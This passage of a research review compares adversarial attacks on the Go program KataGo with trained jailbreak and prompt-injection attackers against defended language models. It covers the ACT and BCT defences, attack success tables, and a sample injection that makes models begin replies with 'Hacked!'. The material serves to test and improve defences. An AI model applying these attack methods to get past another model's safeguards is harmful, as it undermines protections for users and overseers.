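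Wang and colleagues compared their trained attacker with several hand-written strategies. One of these strategies won almost half its games as White against the unpatched KataGo, but none worked well against the patched version. They also describe a search by Lan and colleagues for two stones that, when added to a position, make KataGo play badly at low visits. This is closer to a per-sample attack, but one of the two stones is KataGo's own, and a real opponent could not force KataGo to play it.

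### New adversaries against defended versions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the existing adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended networks. After that, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

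In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and built two more defences of their own. The table includes the May 2023 adversary for comparison. "Early checkpoint" is a version of the cyclic adversary saved before it had learned to make rings. The added compute excludes the compute used to train the starting point, but the share of the defender's compute includes it.

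| Defender | Starting point of the new adversary | GPU-days added | Total as share of defender's compute | Adversary's win rate (defender's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic adversary | 1,155 | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early checkpoint | 1,697 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | May 2023 adversary | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | May 2023 adversary | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
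| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from round eight | 1,005 | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Early checkpoint | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic adversary | 211 | 9% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic adversary | 409 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The adversary that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no gain and cannot legally recapture. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from both of that version's adversaries to the training data. By May this adversary's win rate had fallen to 0%, and the other's had fallen from 65% to 3%. A new adversary then won three quarters of its games at 4,096 visits after only 293 further GPU-days of training.

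Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go from scratch, to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches. The original cyclic adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but a further 409 GPU-days of training produced an adversary that won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is so high because the transformer received only 563 GPU-days of training.

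### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The nine-round defence comes closest to co-training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen version of the latest adversary and 82% against itself. Once KataGo's win rate stopped rising, Tseng and colleagues froze it and trained the adversary further.

They also tested for forgetting, which the image experiments had not done, by playing every adversary against every version of KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The cycling that Hamm and Mehra saw on MNIST did not occur, probably because the training data still included games from every round. The final version therefore passed the test against all the saved attackers, but at 4,096 visits it lost most of its games to the adversary trained against it afterwards.

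The last two adversaries in the nine-round rows had never played against the intermediate versions, so they are the more independent test. They won easily at 512 visits but hardly ever at 4,096, while the adversary carried over from round eight kept winning. A fresh attacker is therefore not always the strongest. It can find weaknesses that an inherited attacker misses, but an inherited one may begin closer to a strategy that still works against deeper search, so a thorough test uses both. Unlike both of Wang and colleagues' adversaries, none of Tseng and colleagues' started from random weights.

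The defence gave some protection. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo lost 97% of games to its cyclic adversary, while the nine-round version lost 59% to its strongest adversary. But the original beat the nine-round version in 66% of games at equal search, so the training seems to have weakened ordinary play.

The percentages slightly understate the attacks' compute relative to the defence's, because they count KataGo's initial training as part of the defence. Of the nine-round version's 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went into making KataGo good at Go. Adversarial training added about 6,600, including the compute for the adversaries it trained against. The early-checkpoint adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of the total but 21% of what adversarial training added.

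Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to update KataGo. An attacker limited to the defender's compute would have received a small fraction of the training these adversaries needed.

### When the attacker gets stuck

The final adversary beat the versions of KataGo from rounds five, six and eight, even at high visits. The adversaries trained in those rounds had done poorly against any version that used 16 visits or more, and judged by their results alone, these three versions were the most robust of the series. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

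In round four, the adversary won about 3% of games against KataGo at 64 visits and was not improving. When Tseng and colleagues restarted the training against KataGo at four visits and gradually raised the number, the adversary began to learn. An attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, so its success rate may stay low even when a successful attack exists. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before improving abruptly, so a flat curve does not prove that training has finished either.

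### Later defences and other games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents ResTNet, a later Go network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, and tests it against the existing cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe ResTNet as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable on a set of cyclic positions. KataGo's developers had already stopped this adversary by changing fewer than one self-play game in a thousand, so resisting it is weak evidence that a new architecture is robust.

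Both Go papers suggest training against a population of opponents as a more promising defence, but a result from the fighting game Street Fighter gives some reason for doubt. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze trained players and trained a new opponent against each until it stopped improving. The new opponents won 91% to 96% of the time against players trained with a simple two-player method, and 94% of the time against players trained in a league against many opponents. These figures come from three runs and one game, so they don't rule out better results from larger populations.

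*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a trained game agent plays badly, without using gradients or training an attacker. Comparing such a search with a trained adversary on the same defended Go program would provide the fourth step of the test.

### A new attacker for each language model

Language models need the same testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers defeat published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In October 2026, researchers reported that an attacker that keeps updating during the attack does better than a frozen one.

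Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained a new attacker for every defended model they tested. Their defence, activation consistency training (ACT), uses pairs of prompts. One prompt makes a harmful request plainly, and the other disguises the same request as a jailbreak. Both end in the same few tokens, usually about six, which close the user's message and open the model's reply. ACT trains the model so that its internal state at those tokens is the same for both prompts:

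$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \left\| h_\theta(p_{\text{jailbreak}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t] \right\|^2$$

Here h[ℓ, t] is the list of numbers that layer ℓ computes at token t, and θ₀ are the frozen original weights. If the original model refuses the plain request, matching its internal state should make the new model refuse the disguised version. A second loss term keeps the model's internal states unchanged on harmless prompts. The rival method, BCT, instead trains the model to answer the jailbreak with the text the original model gave to the plain request.

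Both methods train on about 100 existing jailbreaks per model, so neither includes an attacker that adapts. The attacker in the test is a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO. Its input is the harmful request, three example jailbreaks, and its own earlier attempts with the defender's replies and their scores. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

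| Model | Undefended: fixed prompts | Undefended: trained attacker | ACT: fixed prompts | ACT: trained attacker | BCT: fixed prompts | BCT: trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 4.5% | 1% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 0% | 18.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 2.4% | 14% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 11.2% | 33% | 14.3% | 57% |
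| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 15.3% |

The fixed-prompt and trained-attacker columns measure different things. The fixed test uses 98 requests, with one prepared prompt for each. The trained attacker makes 40 attempts at each of 100 requests, 15 of which it trained on, and a request counts as broken if any attempt works.

Retries alone could explain the jump from 12.2% to 94% on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B. If each of 40 tries had an independent 12.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.5% of requests. Some requests are much harder than others, so the tries aren't independent and the effect of retrying is probably smaller. But the comparison still doesn't show how much the attacker gained from training.

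### A robust model or a weak attacker?

After ACT, the trained attacker broke 1% of requests on GPT-OSS-20B in 40 tries, while a single fixed prompt broke 4.5%. With so few successes, the difference could be chance. The gap is larger for Qwen3-1.7B after BCT, where the trained attacker broke 36% in 40 tries and one fixed prompt broke 51.0%. The trained attacker's result therefore understates that model's weakness.

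The attacker had little chance to learn. It trained on 15 requests, visiting each three times with one update per visit, for a total of 45 updates and about 1,800 attempts. Each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, 0.000005, so 45 updates move it by at most about 0.0002. The trained attacker may therefore differ little from the model it started as, and much of its success against undefended models may come from the example prompts and the chance to read a refusal and try again. Testing an untrained attacker with the same 40 tries would have shown whether this is so, but Shah and colleagues' jailbreak results include no such control.

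The small number of training requests matters more for some defenders than others. Against Phi-4-reasoning after BCT, the attacker broke 67% of the requests it had trained on and 6% of the new ones, which suggests that 15 were too few to learn a general strategy. Against GPT-OSS-20B after ACT, the attacker broke none of its 15 training requests, so poor generalisation can't explain its failure. That result is consistent with either a robust model or an attacker that got stuck, like the one in round four of the Go experiments. Shah and colleagues tried training on 100 requests but got worse results.

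The same attacker still broke 33% of requests on Gemma after ACT, three times the fixed-prompt rate. However, some evidence favours the defence. When Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply, the ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models lost much of their resistance. This makes it less likely that ACT only teaches a model to recite safe reasoning, although this experiment used existing jailbreaks, not attacks designed to defeat ACT.

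The results on prompt injection are much less favourable. In prompt injection, a document that the model is processing contains an instruction to do something else, in this case to begin its reply with "Hacked!". The attacker was smaller, with 1.5 billion weights, but it received 1,200 updates and made about 19,200 attempts. It then had eight tries on each of 108 new examples. Against Qwen3-8B after ACT, fixed attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time on the same benchmark, while the trained attacker succeeded on 59.3% of examples. Eight independent tries at 0.7% would succeed on only 5.5% of examples, so retries explain little of this increase. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker reached 37.0%.

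Making a model print one word is easier than getting dangerous instructions out of it, and ACT trained on different data for each task, so the 37.0% does not predict how well a better jailbreak attacker would do. It does show that a model can resist fixed attacks almost perfectly and still fail more than half the time against a new attacker with a larger training budget. The 1% is best read as the success rate of one lightly trained attacker. Shah and colleagues also used no gradient search, and acknowledge that an attacker with access to the weights might get past the defence.

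The Go experiments suggest how to make the jailbreak test harder. The attacker could start with a checkpoint from early in ACT training, against which it would still succeed often enough to learn, and move to later checkpoints as its success rate rose. Including the fixed prompts among its 40 tries would also ensure that it never does worse than those prompts alone.
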